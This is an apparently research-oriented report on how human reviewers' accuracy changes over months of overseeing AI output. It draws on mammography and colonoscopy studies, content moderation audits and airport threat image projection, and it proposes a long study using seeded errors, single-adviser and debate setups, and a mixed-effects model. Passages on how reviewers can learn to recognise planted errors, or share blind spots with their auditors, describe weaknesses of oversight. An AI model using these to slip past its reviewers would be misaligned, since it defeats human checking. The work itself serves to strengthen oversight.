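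The researchers then waited two years to see which women developed interval cancers, which appear between a normal screening and the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

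ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the interval cancers as a 12% reduction. The counts were 82 and 93, though, and the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to check that AI didn't make interval cancers much more common, and it succeeded at that. It didn't establish that AI makes them rarer.

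The rise in sensitivity also needs some interpretation. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden for at least two more years, and some might never have caused symptoms. (Chance differences between the groups could account for part of the gap too.)

### Did the benefit fade during the trial?

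A rough calculation suggests that the detection rate with AI didn't fall later in the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the detection rates for the first 80,033 women as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, or about 244 and 204 cancers. Subtracting these counts from the final totals leaves about 94 cancers with AI and 58 without among the last 26,000 women, or roughly 7.3 and 4.5 per 1,000.

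The advantage of AI was at least as large towards the end as at the beginning. It may have grown, though chance could explain the increase. By then the 16 radiologists had plenty of practice, with an average of about 3,800 readings each in the AI group.

This result is encouraging for using short trials to predict whether a method will keep working. However, it covers less than two years and combines the effects of all the changes to the workflow. Radiologists could have come to rely more on the AI while getting better at using its marks, leaving the overall result unchanged.

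### Voluntary use in Germany

In the German PRAIM study, radiologists chose when to use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and a case counted as AI-supported if at least one of them had used the AI viewer.

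The viewer tagged more than half of all mammograms as "normal" before anyone read them. It also had a safety net for the cases it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert showed where to look and prompted them to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they recalled about the same share of women either way. The unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists had used the AI viewer more often for cases that the AI classified as normal, so Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's prediction and for which radiologists read the case. Because the study was not randomised, the result depends on their having adjusted for every important difference between the cases read with and without AI.

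Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, and those led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They didn't accept every alert automatically, but accepting a correct alert is a different skill from spotting a cancer when the AI has classified the exam as normal.

| Study | Period | How AI entered the work | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch's experiment | One set of 50 mammograms | Suggested a grade for every image | Correct grades when the AI was right and when it was wrong |
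| MASAI | About 20 months of screening, then two years of follow-up | Replaced most second readings, gave risk scores and marked suspicious spots | Cancers found, false alarms, interval cancers, workload |
| PRAIM | About 20 months of screening | Tagged normal cases and questioned some "normal" decisions | Cancers found, recalls, biopsies |

### How a better programme can hide worse reviewing

A screening programme's sensitivity combines two very different situations. In some cases the AI flags the cancer and the radiologist only has to agree. In others, the AI misses it and the radiologist has to find it alone. The overall figure is:

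sensitivity = (share of cancers the AI flags × sensitivity on those) + (share it misses × sensitivity on those)

Suppose there are 1,000 cancers, and the AI flags 900 of them. These invented figures show what might happen as radiologists grow used to it:

| | Caught when the AI flags the cancer | Caught when the AI misses it | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 792 of 900 (88%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 842 |
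| Third year | 837 of 900 (93%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 847 |

The programme's overall results have improved slightly, but the radiologists now miss 90% of the cancers that the AI misses, up from 50% at the start. The overall results don't show this change, and a software update that made the AI worse would seriously harm the programme's performance.

Dratsch's results are compatible with the good results from MASAI and PRAIM, because AI that is usually right can do more good than harm overall even if its wrong advice badly impairs a reader's judgment. AI oversight needs a reviewer for the cases the AI gets wrong, so an overall result that combines those cases with the ones it gets right is a poor measure of oversight.

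PRAIM's published figures give some information about those cases. The AI tagged every mammogram in the study, but radiologists who weren't using the AI viewer couldn't see the tags. Among women whose mammograms the AI tagged as normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891 cases, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the group without AI, they found 25 in 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000.

That is what one would expect if a "normal" tag made radiologists less careful. If the tag had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Radiologists also spent a median of 16 seconds on cases with the tag and 30 seconds on cases with no tag or alert.

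Other figures suggest that radiologists in the AI group still checked the cases tagged normal. They sent 5.2% of these cases to a joint discussion, compared with 5.1% in the group without AI, and recalled slightly more of the women. The women in the two groups may also have differed, since radiologists chose when to use the viewer. Easy cases are quick to read with or without a tag, and the study couldn't measure reading times without AI. Data on interval cancers among the women with a "normal" tag would show how many cancers each group missed.

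### The AI changes too

Even good long-term records can be hard to interpret, because the AI may be updated over the years. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of the AI system used in MASAI with a newer one on old Norwegian mammograms. The MASAI version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

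If a clinic installed the newer version, its radiologists would have fewer chances to catch cancers that the AI had scored too low, so they might find fewer of them each year without becoming less careful. The GitHub records of people reviewing coding agents have the same problem.

An AI can also behave differently in a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 old mammograms from England's National Health Service, then ran it live at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care. The live cases differed enough from the old ones that the AI's threshold for flagging cases needed recalibration. A laboratory test could therefore mispredict reviewers' later accuracy because the AI behaves differently, even if the reviewers behave exactly as they did in the test.

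### Following the same people

To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow the same radiologists before they get AI, soon after, and much later. The mammography studies do only part of this. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* compares an Israeli screening service's results over three periods around the introduction of AI. It relies on audit reports for the whole team, and each radiologist chose how to work with the AI, so changes in individual performance could cancel out in the team's results.

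More data should arrive soon, because many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told ecancer that programmes need continuous monitoring to see how AI's influence varies over time. Monitoring would be much more informative if programmes recorded each radiologist's decision before and after seeing the AI's advice, along with the version of the AI.

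The best current evidence from research that follows individuals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves. Doctors often do some examinations with AI and others without it, so researchers can check whether the doctors' unaided skill changes.

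### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that doctors might get worse at finding polyps without AI after working with it. The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI and counted how often the doctor found at least one adenoma, the type of polyp that most often leads to bowel cancer.

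Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months afterwards. The drop of six percentage points is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

But this was a before-and-after comparison, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients were also different, and there was no comparison group of clinics that hadn't introduced AI. Three months is a very short time for doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but paid less attention when the AI was off.

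*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
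|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Once they stopped, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as before they started, so their unaided skill had changed little. The experienced doctors showed no clear change at any stage.

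The Norwegian study follows individual doctors better, but it can't rule out a modest loss of skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced group, the 95% interval for the odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower to 12% higher after AI. The drop in the Polish study corresponds to odds about 27% lower, just outside that range.

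Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Perhaps AI dulls people's attention only while they are in the habit of relying on it. That would be reassuring for someone who gives up AI altogether, but a person whose job is to review AI output has to keep using it.

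A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, lasted three years. According to Pedersen and colleagues, doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall during the study, and doctors who were already good at finding polyps improved faster. But doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

The Polish result, if it is right, would also make MASAI harder to interpret. Radiologists in MASAI switched between reading with and without AI, so if using AI made their unaided reading worse, the trial would have made ordinary screening look worse than it is and AI look better by comparison. By the rough calculation above, detection without AI fell from 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women to about 4.5 among the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is at most a reason to check the trial's records for each radiologist.

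## What do content moderation records show about accuracy over time?

Content moderators decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules. Many do this full-time, and a busy moderator can make more decisions in a month than a typical mammogram reader makes in several years. Platforms could use those decisions to track each moderator's accuracy over time, but little public data follows the same moderators for months. Most published figures are for software or whole companies, not individual moderators.

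### Fifteen hundred items a shift

The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes a study in which doctoral student Tania Chatterjee interviewed moderators in India. The moderators routinely had to review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 15 to 20 seconds. They were also expected to be highly accurate and to follow long guidelines, many of them secret.

Moderators often coped by choosing items they could decide quickly and leaving the complicated ones. On some platforms they were more likely to remove a post than to make it less visible, because removal took two steps and reducing visibility took four. A moderator who learns over the months which items to avoid could score higher on accuracy without judging any better.

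Facebook's system allows fewer such choices. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes queues sorted by language and suspected violation, from which software assigns work to thousands of reviewers. Reviewing an item can take a few seconds or many minutes. The company keeps a history of each item, including the decision and how long the reviewer spent on it.

Moderators' work has also become much more like AI oversight. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) of Meta write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that automated systems now make essentially all moderation decisions within their scope, except where the law requires a person to decide. People mostly check samples of those decisions.

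### Checking a sample

The most direct way to measure moderators' accuracy is to have an expert recheck a random sample of their decisions. Moderators make so many decisions that chance is a much smaller problem than in mammography. A moderator who reviews 1,500 items a day makes about 30,000 decisions in a month of 20 working days. If 92% are right and an auditor checks 200 in each of two months, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 2.7 points. With 1,500 checks a month, or 5% of the work, the standard error falls to 1 point, so a three-point drop would be easy to detect.

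The auditors are a bigger problem because they usually share the moderators' rulebook, training and tools. If both groups misread a rule, the audit counts the mistake as a correct decision. If both slowly become more lenient, measured accuracy stays level while real accuracy falls.

Independent mistakes by the auditor have the opposite effect. Suppose the moderator is right 92% of the time and the auditor 95%. On yes-or-no decisions, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

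0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05 ≈ 0.88

The moderator therefore scores 88% rather than 92%. An auditor who can see the original decision might defer to it, which would raise the score. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (Yang, Smart and Theron, 2023) suggests testing for this by showing earlier decisions to one group of reviewers and hiding them from another.

### Agreement between reviewers

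Yang, Smart and Theron, who work at Google, also set out a way to audit reviewers who judge the same items. They demonstrate it on synthetic data, in which three reviewers answer nine questions about each of 1,528 products. The audit has four steps:

1. Calculate how often all the reviewers agree.
2. For each question, calculate Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance.
3. Use a chi-square test to check whether the answers to each question are related to the reviewer's final classification.
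4. Compare the error rates of different teams against the known answers, using a t-test for two teams or an analysis of variance for more.

The formula for kappa is:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the synthetic data it was 0.475 overall but only 0.094 for the third question. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the question may be badly designed. An auditor who looked only at each reviewer's error rate could blame careless reviewers instead.

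Kappa is useful for comparisons over time because it corrects for chance agreement, which depends on how common violations are. If reviewers flag half of all posts, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.475 means they agree about 74% of the time. If they flag only 10%, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and the same kappa means they agree about 91% of the time. A platform where violations became less common could therefore report a large rise in agreement even if its reviewers were no more consistent after allowing for chance.

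However, raters can agree and still be wrong. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) recommends also checking validity where possible, that is, whether the ratings measure what they are supposed to.

### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

*Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters), a system Facebook built to estimate how reliable each reviewer is without an answer key. CLARA starts with items that several reviewers have labelled, sometimes along with scores from machine-learning models. It then estimates together how common each kind of content is, the true label of each item, and each reviewer's "confusion matrix". With only two labels, the confusion matrix amounts to the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.

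The estimates of reviewer reliability and of the true labels depend on each other. If one reviewer keeps disagreeing with colleagues who mostly agree among themselves, CLARA lowers its estimate of that reviewer's reliability and gives their decisions less weight when estimating the true labels. The revised labels then change the reliability estimates for everyone else. CLARA uses Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws plausible values for each unknown given the current values of the others.

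Suppose 10% of posts break the rules, and two reviewers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If their errors are independent and one flags a post while the other passes it, the chance that it breaks the rules is:

(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 27%

If both reviewers flag a post, the chance that they are right is about 97%. The platform can accept that answer and ask for a third review only when the first two disagree. In live use, this approach needed up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting.

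Facebook could run the same calculation every month to see whether a reviewer's sensitivity was falling. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system assesses reviewers' performance accurately and that its estimates of the violation rate remain reliable when reviewer quality changes. But any method that infers the correct decisions from reviewers' own decisions has trouble with mistakes that most of them share. If nearly everyone misunderstands a new rule, the few who understand it will look unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues also found that reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items, and were extending the model to allow for this.

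### Reversals on appeal

When a platform reverses a moderation decision that a user has challenged, it is usually admitting a mistake. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested with them. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so 30% can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that settles disputes, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content, but those cases are even less representative.

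Agarwal and colleagues propose using reversals only to establish a minimum number of errors. If a platform makes a million removals and later admits that 47,000 were wrong, then at least 4.7% were wrong, regardless of who appealed. A platform that had promised an error rate of at most 3% would have missed its target. This conclusion holds unless more than about 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than error, such as restoring posts as a goodwill gesture.

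The number of removals reversed on appeal is only a minimum count of wrongful removals, so it is a poor guide to change over time. If reversals drop from 47,000 to 20,000 the next year, moderators may have wrongly removed fewer posts, users may have appealed less often, or the platform may have become stricter about granting appeals. Either of the last two would lower the count even if moderators made as many mistakes as before. The count also leaves out harmful posts that moderators failed to remove.

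Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that in late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta probably removed more posts wrongly than before, but nobody can calculate from these figures what share of its removals were wrong.

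### When the rulebook changes

A moderator's measured accuracy can fall even if they read every post as carefully as before, because a platform can change its rules from one day to the next and classify a joke it used to allow as hate speech. In contrast, a mammogram reader's standard for what counts as cancer stays fairly stable.

Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 of a moderator's decisions in January and another 1,000 in June. In each sample, 100 of the decisions involve a rule that the platform changes in May. The table shows invented scores for January and three possible explanations of the same overall score in June.

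| | 900 posts under unchanged rules | 100 posts under the changed rule | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| June: moderator is still learning the new rule | 92% | 62% | 89% |
| June: moderator has become careless | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| June: auditor still applies the old rule | 92% | 62% | 89% |

The overall score falls by three points in each case. Scoring decisions under the unchanged rules separately would reveal the careless moderator, but it couldn't show whether the moderator or the auditor was slow to learn the new rule. To find that out, the platform would need someone who certainly knows the new rule to recheck the decisions.

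If only some teams get the new rule, a platform can estimate its effect with difference-in-differences, which Yang and colleagues recommend for changes in how reviewers work. Suppose accuracy falls from 92% to 89% in the teams with the new rule and from 92% to 91% in the others. The estimated effect of the rule is −3 − (−1) = −2 percentage points. The remaining one-point drop, which both groups share, might come from harder posts or from moderators losing interest. The method works only if accuracy would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule.

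Rule changes also affect appeal figures. Snap reports that it overturned 1,012 of 12,246 appealed decisions (8.3%) in its figures on scanning for child sexual abuse material. Its definition of "overturned" includes decisions that were correct when made but no longer fit the policy when Snap reviewed the appeal, so some of the 1,012 may not have been mistakes.

### What platforms publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their moderation, and a common template applied for the first time to the second half of 2025. The template asks for accuracy, precision (the share of removed content that really broke the rules) and recall (another name for sensitivity), but only for automated systems. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results from eight platforms, including these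 four:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

If YouTube's figures are right, its automated system missed nearly all the violations but was still 98.9% accurate, because only about 1% of the content broke the rules.

Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions. Precision of 94% and recall of 95% imply about six wrongful removals and five misses for every 100 correct removals. Accuracy would then be at least about 90% (100 ÷ 111.6), even if the system never correctly left a post alone. Perhaps Snapchat averaged the figures in different ways, but outsiders still can't safely use them to track accuracy from one report to the next.

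None of these figures measures human moderators. In 2019, an expert group commissioned by Facebook asked the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Davy, a former data scientist on a trust and safety team, writes that platforms calculate such measures internally and that Facebook gave the group a non-committal answer.

Researchers can check a platform's decisions from outside, but this doesn't show how accurate its moderators are over time. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had annotators label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, 80% of the hateful ones were still online. We can't treat this figure as the moderators' miss rate, because many of those tweets may never have reached a moderator.

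### Do moderators start to believe what they read?

People tend to believe a claim more if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. This could be a serious problem for moderators, who may see the same false claims every week. Former moderators told The Verge, a news site, that the material they reviewed had gradually made them doubt parts of Holocaust history.

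*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested 199 professional moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, during their working day. All had been with their company for at least three months. They rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, filled in questionnaires, and then rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

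The increase was about the same for true and false headlines, so the moderators seem to have become more inclined to believe any claim they had seen before, without getting worse at telling true claims from false ones.

In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some rated how accurate the headlines were, instead of how interesting, when they first saw them, and this removed the effect for false headlines. A general warning may not be enough, since *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found no significant benefit from telling people that some claims might be false.

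The participants had months of experience, but the experiments measured only effects within one sitting. Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect could build up with repeated exposure and make moderators less effective. That is plausible, but we can't assume that a three-point effect grows in proportion to weeks on the job. The protection seen in the second experiment may extend to moderators who judge whether claims are accurate, but perhaps not to those who only check posts for banned phrases.

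### Half an hour of hate speech

Most experiments on moderation are closer to the short oversight tests than to actual moderation work. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people in South Korea to moderate 100 comments, half of them hateful, for an invented news site. Only 11 participants had experience as moderators. Some participants saw the original comments, while others saw versions that hid the target of the hate or softened the offensive words. One group could click to reveal the original wording.

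The four groups took an average of 18 to 26 minutes to review 100 comments, or 11 to 16 seconds per comment. That is close to the pace of the moderators in India, but 100 comments is a fifteenth of their daily quota. Fatigue rose in every group, including those who saw the softened comments.

Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in all four groups. The group that could reveal the original wording caught 71% of the hateful comments, compared with 62% for the group that saw the originals from the start. This difference could be due to chance, and even if it is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that the tool helped people judge better, because both groups were 79% accurate overall. Since half the comments were hateful, reviewers must have correctly identified about 87% of the harmless comments with the tool and 96% without it. If we treat each group as one reviewer, d' (the ability to tell hateful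 comments from harmless ones) was about 1.7 with the tool and 2.1 without it, while c (reluctance to flag) was 0.3 with it and 0.7 without it. People with the tool flagged more comments but were, if anything, slightly worse at telling the two kinds apart.

Some participants who saw the original comments worried that the hateful opinions might start to seem normal. One had seen nothing wrong with some baseball players' behaviour but began to wonder after reading the comments about them. A professional moderator who reviews 1,500 items a shift would take about 32 minutes to review as many comments as this participant did.

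## How could an oversight test be run over months?

Researchers could give reviewers a short test, then hide known faults, called seeded errors, in the same people's ordinary work for six months and record which ones they catch. Airports already measure security officers this way, and their records show both that the method is practical and how it can mislead.

The main reason to seed errors is to get enough of them. If 1% of an AI's outputs contain errors, experts would have to recheck about 29,000 outputs to find 290 faulty ones, and they would overlook some. Researchers already know where the seeded errors are, so they only have to look up what the reviewer decided.

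### Fake bombs in real luggage

The airport system is called threat image projection (TIP). Now and then, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the officer raises the alarm, the screen shows a message that the threat was artificial, and the officer inspects the bag again without the added image. If the officer lets the bag through, the screen shows a message that they missed the threat.

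Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea, which is older than airport screening, to a comment Donald Broadbent made in 1964 about radar monitors and industrial inspection. Under the European Commission's *EC Regulation 2015/1998* (2015), officers must get no hint that a threat image is coming, and the system must store each officer's results for at least 12 months. If a system shows stored pictures of whole bags instead of adding a threat to the image of a real bag, its library must be large enough that an officer is unlikely to see the same picture twice within 12 months.

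Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million threat images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The machines added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. After about 100 threats, an officer's catch rate had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in catch rates between officers reflected real differences. The number of threats needed for that reliability rose to 189 by the end of the study, when most officers caught nearly everything and their catch rates differed little.

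Officers' catch rate on projected threats also predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers caught 79% of those items on average. By a rough calculation from the fitted model, an officer one standard deviation above average on projected threats would catch about 85%. Buser and colleagues also cite a 2017 study that found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one dataset but none in another.

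### What can go wrong with planted errors

Officers caught a larger share of projected threats than of real items in covert tests, so a TIP score of 90% doesn't mean an officer would catch 90% of real bombs. One reason is that some projected threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 images, and they judged 34% of the images artificial or unrealistic. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, and in others the threat lay in plain view, where a terrorist would be unlikely to leave it.

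Odd-looking threats seem to have a modest effect on the miss rate. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same images to 83 other officers. Threats that lined up badly with the rest of the luggage were easier to spot, but only about one image in six had this problem. Without these alignment errors, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This estimate leaves out threats in implausible places, so the full effect is probably larger.

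Officers may also learn to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues found that catch rates rose over four years, but couldn't tell whether officers had become better at finding threats or had seen the same ones too often. The two image libraries held about 500 different threats, each from four angles, and the airport replaced at least 10% of the images a year. An average officer saw 345 projected threats every six months, so one who stayed for all four years would have seen a typical threat about four or five times.

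Reviewers of AI-written code could recognise seeded changes too, for instance if the changes never have a linked bug report. Researchers can check by asking engineers outside the study to guess which changes are seeded. They can also add new errors every month and see whether reviewers catch them less often than errors that some colleagues have already seen. If so, reviewers have probably been telling each other about the older errors.

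The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audited the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, and reported in *Aviation Security* (2016) that nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP results in 2013. Some new X-ray machines weren't compatible with the software, and staff had to upload results from older machines by hand. GAO later noted that TSA issued new procedures for collecting the data in October 2016. A six-month study could easily lose data in the same way unless the logging is automatic and somebody checks it every week.

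The other problem was keeping the tests secret. Local staff had been running covert tests at 40 airports, and when TSA hired outsiders to repeat them, officers did worse. TSA suspected that officers had often known about the local tests, because staff struggled to find testers the officers wouldn't recognise. A company that studies its own reviewers should therefore keep the list of seeded errors away from the reviewers' team.

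Finally, planting errors changes the reviewers' job. Airports use TIP partly to keep officers alert by making threats less rare, and the instant feedback also helps. But if officers raise the alarm and the machine reports that it projected nothing, they may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. An oversight study should give reviewers only the feedback they would get in normal work, and save the results for a debriefing at the end. If the company plans to keep planting errors permanently, though, the job in the study will match the real one.

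### The study, step by step

A study that combines a short test with seeded errors could run like this:

1. Before the job begins, each reviewer takes a short test of the kind researchers now use, perhaps 60 outputs in an afternoon, half of them faulty.
2. Researchers collect a large bank of outputs from one fixed version of the AI. Experts establish which are faulty and where the fault is. The researchers also save the AI advice that goes with each output, such as the transcript of a debate.
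3. A computer randomly assigns each reviewer to work unaided, with a single AI adviser (as in consultancy), or with a debate between two AIs.
4. For six months, the reviewers do their normal work. About 1% of the outputs in their queue are faulty ones from the bank and another 1% are sound ones from the bank, all in random positions.
5. The software records each decision, the reviewer's stated reason, the time spent on the output and the time since the last break.
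6. At the end, everyone takes a second short test, with new outputs as difficult as those in the first.

The test includes sound outputs from the bank to measure false alarms, which most airport systems can't measure. Hofer recommends that airports use d' and a related measure, A', rather than the hit rate alone.

The second short test helps distinguish reviewers who can no longer find faults from those who have stopped looking. Suppose a reviewer catches 85% of faults in both tests, but their catch rate at work falls from 80% to 65%. This reviewer can still find faults and is probably checking less carefully, so a lighter workload or more variety might help. If their score on the second test had also fallen, to 70%, retraining would make more sense.

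### Separating the causes

Researchers can test reviewers on a fixed bank of AI outputs. The live AI will probably change during the study, and so will the faults that reviewers face. The outputs in the bank stay the same, so if reviewers catch fewer of the faults in them over time, the reviewers have changed. No reviewer should see the same output twice, but researchers can still use every output in each period. Half the reviewers see set A in month 1 and set B in month 6, and the other half see set B first. If one set is harder, the difference cancels out across the two groups.

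The frozen set can show that reviewers changed, but not why. If the live AI improves, people may reasonably relax and then miss more of the old faults. To test this, researchers could have some reviewers work only with the original version of the AI. Judges also can't question a saved transcript, so researchers who want live questioning have to keep the original model running for the whole study.

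Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to have errors seeded in 0.5%, 1% or 4% of the outputs they check, without telling them their rate. If reviewers at 4% catch a larger share of the errors, the higher prevalence is the cause, because the groups are otherwise the same on average. Researchers can then estimate how much of any decline in reviewers' accuracy comes from the live AI making fewer mistakes. The 0.5% rate is the most realistic for a good AI, but it takes twice as long as the 1% rate to produce the same number of seeded errors.

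A test could include a group that reviews the same outputs without AI advice, because reviewers can get bored, tired or more skilled even without it. If this group's accuracy holds steady while the advised group's declines, the advice is the likely reason. Wang and Baiocchi define this extra change as the habituation effect.

Michael and colleagues introduced debate months before consultancy, which mixed the effect of the method with the effect of practice. Randomly assigning people to methods on the first day would give both groups the same amount of practice throughout. Researchers could then compare debate's lead in month 1 with its lead in month 6.

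Staggering reviewers' start dates would help separate the effect of time in the role from the effects of events such as a product launch. If everyone started in January, every reviewer's sixth month would be June, and a stressful launch that month would look like an effect of time in the role. Half the reviewers could instead start three months later, so that in June some would be in their sixth month and others in their third.

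### A model for catching an error

A single statistical model can estimate these effects together. It predicts the log-odds that a reviewer catches a seeded error, which is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a catch. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and log-odds of 1.39 mean an 80% chance. The model is:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ Month + β₂ Hours + β₃ Rate + β₄ Aided + β₅ Debate + β₆ (Aided × Month) + β₇ (Debate × Month) + uᵢ + wᵢ Month + vⱼ

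Month is the number of months in the role, starting at 0. Hours is the number of hours since the last break. Rate counts how many times the seeding rate has doubled from 1%, so it is 2 for a rate of 4%. Aided is 1 for everyone who gets AI advice and 0 for the unaided group. Debate is 1 only for the debate group. β₀ describes how an average unaided reviewer does on an average error in the first month, when just back from a break.

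The last three terms make this a mixed-effects model. Here uᵢ is the skill of reviewer i, wᵢ is how much faster or slower than average that reviewer changes, and vⱼ is how easy error j is to catch. The model treats each as a draw from a bell curve and estimates that curve's width.

| Coefficient | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| β₁ (Month) | Do unaided reviewers catch more or fewer errors with each month in the role? |
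| β₂ (Hours) | Do people catch fewer errors the longer they work without a break? |
| β₃ (Rate) | How much more do people catch when errors are twice as common? |
| β₄ (Aided) | Does a single AI adviser help at the start? |
| β₅ (Debate) | Is debate better than a single adviser at the start? |
| β₆ (Aided × Month) | Does the benefit of AI advice grow or shrink with use? |
| β₇ (Debate × Month) | Does debate's lead over a single adviser last? |
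| Spread of uᵢ | How much do reviewers differ in skill? |
| Spread of wᵢ | Do some reviewers decline much faster than others? |
| Spread of vⱼ | How much do the errors differ in difficulty? |

Existing debate experiments mostly estimate β₅, but β₇ matters just as much to an AI laboratory choosing a method for the next year. Suppose reviewers start out catching 85% of errors with debate and 75% with a single adviser. Their log-odds are 1.73 and 1.10, so β₅ is about 0.64. If β₇ is −0.15 per month, debate's advantage disappears after 0.64 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 4.2 months, and debate is the worse method from then on.

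A lead can shrink in log-odds without shrinking in percentage points. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% with debate and from 80% to 70% with a single adviser, debate stays ten points ahead, but its lead in log-odds drops from 0.81 to 0.54. Researchers should convert their results back into percentages before concluding that an advantage is shrinking. If one method overtakes the other, it does so on both scales.

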